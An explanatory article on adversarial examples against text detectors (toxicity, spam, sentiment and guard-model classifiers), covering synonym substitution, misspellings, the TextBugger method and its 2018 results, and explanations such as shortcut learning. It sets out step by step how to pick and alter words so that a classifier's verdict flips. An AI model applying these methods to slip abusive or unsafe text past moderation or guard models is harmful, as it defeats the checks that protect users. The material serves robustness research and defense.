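# Why small changes of wording fool text detectors: synonym-substitution attacks and judging by meaning

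## Text detectors and adversarial examples

A text detector is a program that scores a piece of writing and flags it when the score passes a set threshold. Developers build most detectors with machine learning, training a statistical model on texts that people have labelled, for instance as abusive or acceptable, so that it can label new texts the same way. News sites and AI companies use detectors because human moderators cannot read everything. With many detectors, replacing a few words of a flagged text with near-synonyms can remove the flag, even though a human reader would take both versions to mean the same thing. Researchers have written programs that search for such replacements, and they call the altered texts adversarial examples.

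A toxicity detector flags insulting or abusive comments. A fake-news detector flags articles and posts whose claims are probably false or invented. A guard model is a language model that classifies the messages going into or coming out of a chatbot as safe or unsafe. A machine-text detector estimates whether a language model or a person wrote a passage. Much of the evidence about detectors, however, comes from attacks on classifiers that only sort film reviews into positive and negative. Researchers often use film reviews because large labelled collections exist and the examples are harmless.

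### From text to verdict

Before a detector scores a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that make up the model's vocabulary. If the tokens are whole words, every word missing from the vocabulary, including almost every misspelling, becomes the same "unknown" token, and the model loses the information that word carried. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018 and the basis of many detectors since, avoids most of this loss by cutting unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases* (2023) gives the example of "babbling", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ba" and "bbling". The pieces may not make sense. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows the same tokenizer splitting "natuee", a misspelling that people easily read as "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", while a tokenizer that splits only at spaces produces the unknown token.

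Each token then receives an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. Training arranges these lists so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have a cosine of 1. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and lists at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A sentence encoder produces one embedding for a whole text, and the cosine of two such embeddings is an automatic estimate of how close the texts are in meaning.

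BERT's successive layers revise each token's initial embedding according to the tokens around it, so "cold" has different numbers in "a cold drink" and in "a cold performance". BERT learns to do this by training as a masked language model. Its developers hide some of the words in ordinary text and adjust the model until it predicts them well from the rest. This stage needs no human labels. To make a detector, developers add a small output layer and train the model further on labelled examples, so that it produces a score for each possible label.

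Perspective API is a free toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues' *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) reports that it launched in 2017 and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. It scores a comment between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Each site that uses the service chooses its own threshold. In Talk, a commenting system for news sites, the default was 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A commenter whose draft scored above 0.8 received a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version scored below the threshold, Talk published it at once; otherwise the comment went to a moderator. Someone whose draft scored 0.83 could therefore get it published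 without making it polite, by finding a wording that scored a few hundredths lower.

A score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the comment is toxic, although Talk's documentation does express the threshold as a percentage. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the score against a collection in which exactly half the texts were toxic, a mix unlike any real comment section. Researchers who used the tool chose their own thresholds from study to study, often without reporting them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

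### Defining an adversarial example

By 2004, researchers had demonstrated ways to defeat simple spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025). The term "adversarial example" comes from later work on image recognition. The standard illustration, which TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reproduces, is a photograph of a pig. Adding a faint pattern of noise makes an image classifier label it an airliner with great confidence, although nobody can see any difference between the original and the altered picture.

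An image is a grid of brightness values, and each value can shift by a tiny amount, which makes similarity easy to define. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) writes the condition as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and ε is the limit on the overall change in pixel values. The researcher sets ε low enough that people can't see the change.

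Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed by tiny amounts as an image's pixels can. No word lies one per cent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot directly apply the usual method for images, which follows the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the input raises the model's error fastest). *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) adds that a reader can perceive every change to a text. A narrow exception is the use of characters that do not show on the screen or letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, which are among the edits that *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tests against machine-text detectors. A reader may well miss these edits, but a program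 that compares character codes will detect them.

Since an edit to the words themselves is always visible, the researcher has to state what counts as similar. Let x be the original text, y its correct label and f the detector, so that f(x) is the detector's verdict on x. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example when

f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and  sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

The first condition is that the detector classified the original correctly, since an attacker gains nothing by altering a text that the detector already gets wrong. The second is that the detector gets the altered text wrong. For a detector with two labels, this means the verdict flips, from toxic to acceptable or the reverse. The third is that the two texts score at least ε on some measure of similarity, so ε is now a minimum rather than the maximum it was for images. The definition also assumes that y is still the correct label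 for x′, which the similarity condition is meant to make plausible.

What counts as an adversarial example depends mostly on the choice of the similarity measure sim. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the cosine similarity of sentence-encoder embeddings and requires a value of at least 0.84. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) limits the share of words that differ and draws the replacements from a fixed list of synonyms for each word. Without such a list, counting changed words is a poor guide to meaning, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes one word and reverses a review, while a faithful paraphrase may change almost every word.

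Sentence encoders can also make mistakes, such as giving a high similarity score to two texts that differ in meaning, a case that *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) considers. The attack then counts as a success against the detector, although the flaw is in the encoder. Many authors call any altered text that passes their automatic check "valid". A stricter definition, which is more useful for judging detectors, requires that people judge the meaning to be unchanged.

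### Characters, words and sentences

Attacks alter text at three levels, which a short film review can illustrate: "Perfect performance by the actor."

| Level | Altered review | Typical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "Perfcet performance by the actor." | Swapped, missing, added or look-alike letters |
| Word | "Spotless performance by the actor." | Replaced words, usually by supposed synonyms |
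| Sentence | "The actor did not put a foot wrong." | Paraphrase, or an added sentence |

The word-level version is a real case from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), in which a BERT-based classifier labels the "spotless" review negative with a reported confidence of 100%. The other two versions are invented examples, and a given classifier may well handle them correctly.

Character-level edits alter a word so that a reader can still recognize it but the tokenizer breaks it into fragments. They often succeed, but Yang and colleagues note that a spell checker could easily remove them. Word-level edits survive a spell checker because the replacement, such as "spotless", is a correctly spelled word. A synonym-substitution attack searches for such replacements by trying supposed synonyms until the detector's verdict changes. BERT-Attack is one example, and TextBugger combines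 such replacements with misspellings.

The sentence level is a looser category. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) includes both paraphrases and added distracting sentences in it, though an added sentence leaves the original wording intact and a paraphrase may replace all of it. Researchers also disagree about how well rephrasing preserves meaning. Yang and colleagues consider it hard to rephrase a text automatically without damaging its meaning, while *Modeling the Attack* describes sentence-level changes as meaning-preserving and the most sophisticated kind. The levels describe only where an edit falls. For example, *Modeling the Attack* counts replacing a word with its antonym as a word-level change, though such an edit is unlikely to preserve the meaning.

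### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds an edit that fools a detector depends on their access to it. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can then use the model's internals to compute which parts of the input most affect the output. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial service, but developers use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

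Some black-box services return the score, so an attacker can tell whether an edit moved the text closer to the threshold even when the verdict stayed the same. Others return only the verdict, which makes the search harder. Talk gave commenters only a verdict, warning them that a draft was over the threshold and allowing them one revision. An attacker may also build a substitute model, search for adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the real target, since examples that fool one model often fool another.

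### Measuring an attack

Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 1,000 texts and it classifies 900 correctly. The attack leaves the other 100 alone, because the detector is already wrong about them. Of the 900 it flips 720. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose verdict changes, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all the test texts that the detector still classifies correctly once the attack has run. The detector is still right on 180 texts out of 1,000, so this figure is 18%. The two measures are linked:

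after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In the example, the after-attack accuracy is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or 18%. Neither this figure nor the attack's success rate is enough alone. If a detector classifies only 200 of the 1,000 texts correctly and the attack fools it on 20 of those, its after-attack accuracy is also 18%, but the attack's success rate is only 10%.

Real results can look much like the invented ones. In a run that TextAttack documents, a misspelling attack was run on a film-review classifier that had judged 157 of 200 reviews correctly. The attack changed the classifier's answer on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and left it correct on only 29 of the 200, or 14.5%.

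Two further measures are the perturbation rate, which is the share of a text's words that the attack changed, and the number of times the attacker queried the model. In TextAttack's run, the perturbation rate averaged 15.5% over the successful attacks, or roughly three words per review, since the reviews averaged about 19 words. The number of queries averaged 32.7. A high success rate means little without limits on these quantities. Li and colleagues observe that most existing attacks set no cap on the perturbation rate and sometimes change every word in a sentence. In their own tests, they allow changes to at most 30% of the words in news items, which average 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which average 208. Even these limits permit about 13 changed words in a news item and 20 in a review.

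Success rates from different papers are hard to compare when the attacks meet different similarity requirements. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, note that one well-known attack had a higher reported success rate than an earlier one but used looser similarity requirements. When they held the requirements constant, the earlier attack's search method was more successful.

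An attack's success rate also depends on whether it searches for edits that work. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small relative of BERT to recognise spam text messages, then made preset changes to a few messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network", adding spaces and appending a friendly closing phrase. None of the spam passed as legitimate. In the same study, an attack that used the gradients of a handwritten-digit classifier to compute its changes cut accuracy from 98.63% to 0.41% at its strongest setting. The text experiment was small and its edits were mild, so it cannot establish that the spam filter is robust. Synonym-substitution attacks rely on a filter's scores to choose their edits, and this experiment did not use those scores.

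## Why trained detectors depend on particular words

Replacing a few words can fool a detector only if its score depends heavily on those words. Ordinary training makes this likely because it adjusts the detector to predict the labels of its training texts from any property that helps, whether or not a person would accept that property as a reason for the verdict. Single words often help a great deal. A comment that contains "idiot" is more likely to be abusive than one that does not, and a review that contains "terrible" is more likely to be negative.

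### How a word gets its weight

The simplest trained detector is linear. It has one number, a weight, for every word in its vocabulary. To score a text, it adds up the weights of the words and a constant called the bias. The logistic function then turns the sum s into a score p between 0 and 1:

s = bias + sum of the word weights,  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that a linear detector flags a film review as negative when p is above 0.5, which is the case exactly when s is above 0. Its bias is −1.5, "the", "was" and "and" have a weight of 0, and the other weights (all invented) are these:

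| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| terrible | 2.6 |
| weak | 1.1 |
| plot | 0.2 |
| dire | 0.1 |
| acting | −0.1 |

For "the plot was terrible and the acting weak", s is 0.2 + 2.6 − 0.1 + 1.1 − 1.5 = 2.3. The logistic function converts this to a score of 0.91, and the detector flags the review. Replacing "terrible" with "dire" lowers s to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, so the detector no longer flags the review, although a reader would find it just as negative.

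The gap between 2.6 and 0.1 can arise even if the two words are equally good signs of a negative review. Training starts with all weights at zero and changes them in small steps. In each step, the weight of a word changes by

Δw = η × Σ (y − p)

where the sum runs over the training texts that contain the word, y is 1 for a negative review and 0 for a positive one, p is the current score, and η is a small step size. Texts without the word contribute nothing to its weight. Say that "terrible" occurs in 1,000 training reviews, 900 of them negative, and "dire" in 10, of which 9 are negative. At the start every review scores 0.5, so each negative review adds 0.5 to the sum and each positive one subtracts 0.5. With η at 0.001, the first step gives "terrible" a weight of 0.4 and "dire" a weight of 0.004.

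Later steps may never close this gap. As "terrible", "awful" and "boring" gain weight, the detector gets most negative reviews right and y − p shrinks towards zero. Further training then raises the weight of "dire" very little, especially if the reviews containing it also contain a more common negative word. Developers also tend to stop training early or penalise large weights, because a pattern in ten reviews could be an accident. This is a sensible precaution, but it keeps the weight of a rare word close to zero, whatever the word means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in neural networks, where cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

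### What context-reading models change

A linear detector cannot connect "dire" with "terrible". BERT and similar models can, because pretraining on unlabelled text gives such words similar embeddings. When labelled examples train such a model to respond to "terrible", some of that response carries over to "dire". The model can also use the surrounding words, as in "not terrible" or "in dire need".

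Pretraining appears to make networks less dependent on particular words. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) replaced randomly chosen words in film reviews with random synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Two older types of network without BERT's kind of pretraining lost 13 and 18 percentage points of accuracy. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer and better-tuned pretraining, lost about 6, falling from 93.4% to 87.3%. The networks also differ in other ways, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

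But the labelled stage of training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and a model that can use the whole context may rely on only part of it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted such a feature while training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into a few of the positive training reviews and another actor's name into a few of the negative ones. The names appeared in about 72 of the 24,862 reviews, or 0.3%. The researchers then replaced the actor's name in each test review with the name they had planted in training reviews with the opposite label. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. When they put the names into 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a mismatched name.

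To find out how the name affected the verdict, the researchers ran the model on pairs of reviews that differed only in the name and swapped activations between the two runs, one component at a time. An early layer retrieved information about the name at the name's position. A few attention heads in the last layers, which move information between positions in a text, then carried it to the position where the model predicts the label. Copying only this pathway's activations from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the loss of accuracy on positive reviews. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, these heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole input.

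The experiment shows how easily a model that reads words in context can come to base its verdict on a single name, and it traces how this happens inside the model. However, one actor's name is not a synonym for another's, and the researchers planted this cue in a small model that is now old.

### Searching for the worst case

A detector can handle nearly all synonyms correctly and still fail under attack, because an attacker can choose from a vast number of versions of a text. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving detectors robust, defines the permitted versions as all those in which each word either stays the same or is replaced by one of its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The detector counts as robust on that text only if it labels every permitted version correctly.

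If a text has ten replaceable words with ten possible substitutes each, then each word has eleven options, counting the original, and the text has 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible versions. A detector that was wrong about only one version in a billion would still be wrong about 26 or so, and the attacker needs only one of those.

The attacker doesn't have to try every combination. In a linear detector the effects of replacements add up, so testing the 100 single replacements one by one is enough to find the most damaging combination. Ten replacements that each lower s by only 0.25 would take a text from 2.3 to −0.2, the same fall that "dire" caused in one step. In BERT the effect of one replacement depends on the others, but the attacker can still use the score after each trial to guide the search.

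Mozes and colleagues measured how much the choice of synonym matters. They again picked the words to replace at random, but for each word took the synonym that most reduced the model's confidence in the correct label. RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews was 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with these. For one of the older networks, the figures were 64.7% and 3.2%. The TextBugger and BERT-Attack papers report comparable tests of how much it matters which words an attack changes.

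### Rewording without an attacker

Models also change their answers when text is reworded without any attempt to fool them. Some of the most direct evidence comes from textual entailment, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face." Entailment models don't flag harmful text, but developers train them in the same way as detectors and often start from the same pretrained models.

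Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six entailment models from the RoBERTa, BART and DeBERTa families, all trained on the MultiNLI dataset. For each premise-hypothesis pair that a model classified correctly, they had a language model write five rewordings of the hypothesis, such as "The sweat had built up on his face." They kept a rewording only if the entailment model itself judged that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Then they gave the model the same premise with each remaining rewording.

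For 12.9% of the MultiNLI pairs, at least one of the five rewordings changed the answer, even though the models had classified the original and reworded sentences as meaning the same. On SNLI and ANLI, two collections that the models had not trained on, the average was 23.7%. The ANLI part of that average is hard to interpret. The models got only 27% to 53% of its pairs right, when guessing would give about a third, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky and easily changed by a rewording. On SNLI, where accuracy was between 84% and 89%, a rewording changed the answer for 16.5% of the pairs.

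Two annotators compared 100 rewordings with the originals and judged 99% of them equivalent. But each pair had five rewordings, so a fault rate of 1% could leave up to 5% of pairs with an unfaithful one. Faulty rewordings could therefore explain some of the 12.9% of pairs in which an answer changed, though probably not most. Counting a pair if any of its five rewordings changed an answer also makes the models look more erratic than testing a single rewording would. The share of individual rewordings that changed an answer is between 2.6%, if one in five did so in each affected pair, and 12.9%, if all five did.

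Arakelyan and colleagues also report that about half of the changes on MultiNLI went to the opposite answer, but their count includes every change away from "neutral", which has no opposite. Among the pairs whose correct answer was entailment, 13.4% changed but only 2.8% changed to contradiction. Larger models were slightly more consistent, with the rate of changed answers on MultiNLI falling from 13.8% for the smallest DeBERTa model to 11.5% for the two larger ones. The rewordings that changed an answer were about as close to the originals, by sentence-encoder distance, as those that did not, so this distance would have been little help in predicting which rewordings would change an answer.

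### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations for this sensitivity. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it holds |
|---|---|
| Shortcut learning | Accuracy collapses on test data from which an easy cue is missing |
| Word–label correlations in the training data | The most strongly correlated words sway a model even without any context |
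| Predictive but fragile features | The patterns that an attack alters are enough, on their own, to train a working classifier |
| Rare replacement words | Any rare synonym does damage, and common synonyms do little |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Errors increase on all unfamiliar text, with or without an attack |

In their review of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. They also cite a language test in which BERT had to find the correct line of argument. The presence of the word "not" was enough to beat chance, and BERT's performance dropped to chance after researchers removed such cues from the data. They regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence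 of shortcuts.

A closer parallel to "terrible" than the grass example is a picture, from the same review article, of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Grass has nothing to do with being a cow, but texture is a real attribute of animals, just as "terrible" is a large part of what makes the review negative. The networks treat texture as though it were the whole definition of the animal. A detector that responds to "terrible" but not to "dire" makes a similar mistake, since it treats one way of expressing a judgement as the judgement itself.

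**Word–label correlations.** Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, locate the cause in the data. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should reveal the label, because "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence as easily as in a sincere one. Any correlation between one word and a label is then an artefact of how people wrote or collected the texts. To model this, they imagine starting from a perfectly balanced collection and discarding, with probability r, each negative text that contains "amazing". Among the remaining texts with that word, the positive share is

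1 / (2 − r)

which is 50% when r is 0 and about 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more texts in the same way does not bring the share back to 50%. It only makes the imbalance easier to detect. A word that goes with positive texts 55% of the time lies just one standard error from balance after 100 occurrences, but ten standard errors after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues found far more words in SNLI with a statistically detectable imbalance than earlier methods had, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". They then gave models a single word as the entire input. A model trained on SNLI gave a class a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word was among the 50 most strongly correlated with that class than when it was among the 50 least correlated. For a model trained on a collection about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points, which fits the prediction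 that larger collections contain more detectable artefacts. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not carry over fully to words in a sentence.

They also concede that using "amazing" as evidence is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. Their argument shows why a model's accuracy is poor proof that it understands the text, but not that a detector would do better by ignoring such words.

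In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but a given model might rely on other evidence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a classifier uses such correlations. One language model proposes surface patterns that are common in the data but not logically necessary for the task, and a statistical test keeps those that correlate with a label. A second language model edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between premise and hypothesis, and a third checks the edit. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, the classifier was using the pattern.

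On MultiNLI, the procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which was unaffected by the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on. Two models trained on the same data can therefore depend on different features of the wording, so the data cannot be the full explanation. For film reviews, the procedure confirmed no patterns. This is weak evidence that review classifiers do not depend on particular words, because a search for patterns irrelevant to the task tends to miss relevant words like "terrible".

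In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 study of images, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change. Some useful features are not robust, and standard training does not distinguish them from those that are.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph so slightly that people would still recognise the original object, but a classifier assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photograph with that wrong class, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.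 In a harder variant, they replaced each class with the same wrong class every time, which made the visible features misleading, and the network still reached 43.7%. The faint patterns in the alterations must therefore carry real information about the classes. This helps to explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

The definition also applies to text. The word "terrible" is a useful feature of negative reviews, but it is not robust, because an attacker can swap it for a synonym. Unlike the patterns in the photographs, which mean nothing to people, "terrible" has an obvious meaning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers an account closer to the case of words, proposing that many fragile features are small, highly predictive parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. By analogy, a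 single strong word could play the same part in a review, although the paper's examples are images.

Other researchers dispute how widely the account applies, even for images, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are generally useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of trained weights. If a synonym attack exploited only such a bug, the altered text would probably not fool a separately trained detector.

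**Rare replacement words.** In the linear example, replacing "terrible" with "dire" worked because "dire" was rare and had almost no weight. The swap had nearly the same effect as deleting "terrible", giving a score of 0.45 where deletion would have given 0.43. Mozes and colleagues found that attacks favour rarer words. When the genetic attack of Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues was used on film reviews, the replacement was typically about 16 times less frequent in the training data than the original. Another attack changed RoBERTa's classification from positive to negative by turning "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy".

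But rarity alone cannot be the cause. In the experiment with random and worst-case synonyms, both kinds were almost equally rare, yet the worst-case ones did far more damage. If a rare word merely removed evidence, both should have done similar harm. The worst-case synonyms probably also supply evidence for the wrong label, as "impertinent" and "odoriferous" do. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) also suggests that rarity is not enough. Four automatic attacks and a group of human writers all chose replacements less frequent than the original words, the humans by the smallest margin, and they did so in failed attempts as well as successful ones. They may have chosen rarer words partly because most synonyms of a common word are less common than the word itself.

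There is also evidence that attacks work partly because the replacement words are rarer than the originals. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the originals, the attacks became much weaker. But this restriction also left fewer candidates, which they think explains the drop, so the test does not separate the two effects.

Detectors may also fail on altered text because it is unlike their training data. "Impertinent odoriferous and playful" is an odd phrase, even apart from its rare words, and a detector has had little chance to learn how to handle such text. If unfamiliarity is the problem, adding altered texts to the training data should help, and Hauser and colleagues have tested this kind of data augmentation. Consistent with this explanation, the entailment models changed their answers more often on SNLI than on MultiNLI, which they were trained on. But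 fluent rewordings also changed answers on MultiNLI, where the subject matter and style were familiar.

Unfamiliarity alone is also not enough to predict which texts will cause errors. Geirhos and colleagues note that image networks often give confident answers on very strange inputs, such as classifying an abstract pattern as a guitar when it keeps only a few of a guitar's features. On their account, the result depends on whether the features that the network relies on are still present. A text detector may therefore be more likely to classify a strange sentence correctly if it keeps the word "terrible" than an ordinary sentence that uses "dire".

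## TextBugger: misspellings and neighbouring words

TextBugger is a program that tries to fool a text detector by automatically finding the few words the detector's score depends on, then misspelling or replacing them. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested it on 15 publicly available classifiers, including Perspective API and services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM that judge whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. BERT appeared in the same year, so the results are for an earlier generation of detectors.

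### Finding the important words

TextBugger has a white-box and a black-box version, which differ in how they rank the words of a text. Let F_y(x) be the detector's confidence in the correct label y when it reads the text x. In the white-box version, the importance of the i-th word is the derivative

C_i = ∂F_y(x) / ∂x_i

which measures how quickly the confidence changes when the numbers that stand for the word change. The full table of these derivatives, for every word and every label, is the Jacobian matrix.

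The invented linear detector from the previous section gave "the plot was terrible and the acting weak" a score of 0.91 for being negative. If x_i is the number of times a word occurs, the derivative of the score p with respect to x_i is p(1 − p) times the word's weight. The derivative is 0.22 for "terrible", 0.09 for "weak" and less than 0.02 for every other word, so TextBugger would start with "terrible".

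In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the scores. TextBugger first splits the text into sentences and submits each one to the detector on its own. It sets aside any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text and sorts the others by the detector's confidence. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts, while a few carry the opinion. Beginning with the highest-ranked sentence, the program then deletes one word at a time and records how far the confidence falls:

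C_j = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_{j−1}, w_{j+1}, …, w_m)

Deleting "terrible" from the example lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.43, so its importance is 0.48. "Weak" has an importance of 0.14 and "plot" 0.02. The importance of "acting" is slightly below zero, because the score rises without it. The order is the same as with the derivatives, but this method needs more queries and no access to the weights. The eight-word review takes one query for the original, eight for the deletions, and up to five more for each word the program edits.

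### Five ways to change a word

For each important word, TextBugger prepares five kinds of edit. Li and colleagues illustrate them with words from a film review, such as "foolish":

| Edit | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | Only in words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | Never the first or last letter |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh | Never the first or last letter; only in words of more than four letters |
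| Replace a character | fo0lish | A look-alike, or a neighbouring key on the keyboard |
| Replace the word | silly | One of the word's five nearest neighbours among GloVe embeddings |

(The first example breaks its own rule, since "foolish" has seven letters.)

The program puts each candidate into the text, queries the detector, and keeps the one that most lowers its confidence in the correct label. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the program moves on to the next word, leaving its earlier edits in place. This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back to try another combination. After every edit, the program also uses a sentence encoder to compare the altered text with the original, and stops if the cosine similarity is 0.8 or lower.

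Four of the five edits change characters, mainly to turn an important word into one that is not in the detector's vocabulary. There are about 209 billion (26^8) possible strings of eight letters, and the vocabulary contains only a tiny fraction of them, so a misspelling of "terrible" will almost certainly be missing. A detector with a vocabulary of whole words replaces the misspelling with the "unknown" token. If that token has a weight of 0 in the linear detector, misspelling "terrible" lowers the score to 0.43, exactly as deleting it does, but a reader can still recognise the word.

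The greedy search picks this misspelling over "dire", which lowers the score only to 0.45. In a detector of this type, a misspelling removes all of the original word's influence on the score, while a neighbouring word usually keeps some of it. This probably explains much of why TextBugger seldom replaced a word with a neighbouring one. Replacement was the least used edit in the tests on toxicity detectors, and Li and colleagues also found it among the less used edits against the sentiment services. The most common edits were inserted spaces against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services and look-alike characters against IBM's.

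The replacement words come from GloVe, a set of word embeddings that Stanford researchers trained on text from the web. Li and colleagues chose it because in word2vec, another set of embeddings, the nearest neighbour of "worst" could be "better", which would reverse the meaning of a review. But GloVe's embeddings are also based on context, and opposites often occur in the same contexts, so Li and colleagues overstate the case when they describe its neighbours as "guaranteed to be semantically similar".

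Some of the neighbours are synonyms, such as "silly" for "foolish" and "terribly" for "awfully", but many are not. The program also replaced "cliches" with "cliche" and "no" with "No". Capitalising a letter can affect the detector's verdict because some embedding sets list "no" and "No" as separate words with separate numbers.

In one published example, Amazon's service classified a disappointed review of a Jodie Foster film as negative with 100% confidence. TextBugger put look-alike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible" and a space into "weak". The service then classified the review as positive with 89% confidence.

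### Results in 2018

For the white-box tests, Li and colleagues trained three classifiers on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 216 words. They used a linear model; a convolutional network (CNN), which detects telling short phrases; and an LSTM, a network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. TextBugger changed the linear model's verdict on 95.2% of the reviews, the CNN's on 90.5% and the LSTM's on 86.7%. Against the CNN, it altered 4.2% of the words, or about nine per review. The CNN's accuracy before the attack was 89.4%, so it would have classified only about 8.5% of all the reviews correctly afterwards.

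A baseline that picked words at random fooled the CNN on only 1.3% of the reviews, even though it altered 10% of the words. Most words in a long review hardly affect the classification, so an attack that doesn't use the detector's scores rarely hits the ones that do. But the comparison may exaggerate how much picking the right words matters, because Li and colleagues do not state how the baseline edited its words, and TextBugger also chose the most damaging of several edits.

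The researchers also adapted two attacks from image recognition. These compute the most damaging shift in the words' embeddings, then substitute the real words nearest to the shifted positions. The attacks succeeded on 36.2% and 23.9% of the reviews. The nearest real word can be some distance from the shifted position, so the substitution loses much of the damage.

The table below gives the results of the black-box tests, in which Li and colleagues could not see the inner workings of the services they attacked. The last column shows the attack's success after a spelling checker had corrected the altered texts.

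| Service | Texts | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success after spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | IMDB reviews | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB reviews | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB reviews | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud | IMDB reviews | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
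| Google Perspective | Wikipedia comments | 98.7% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

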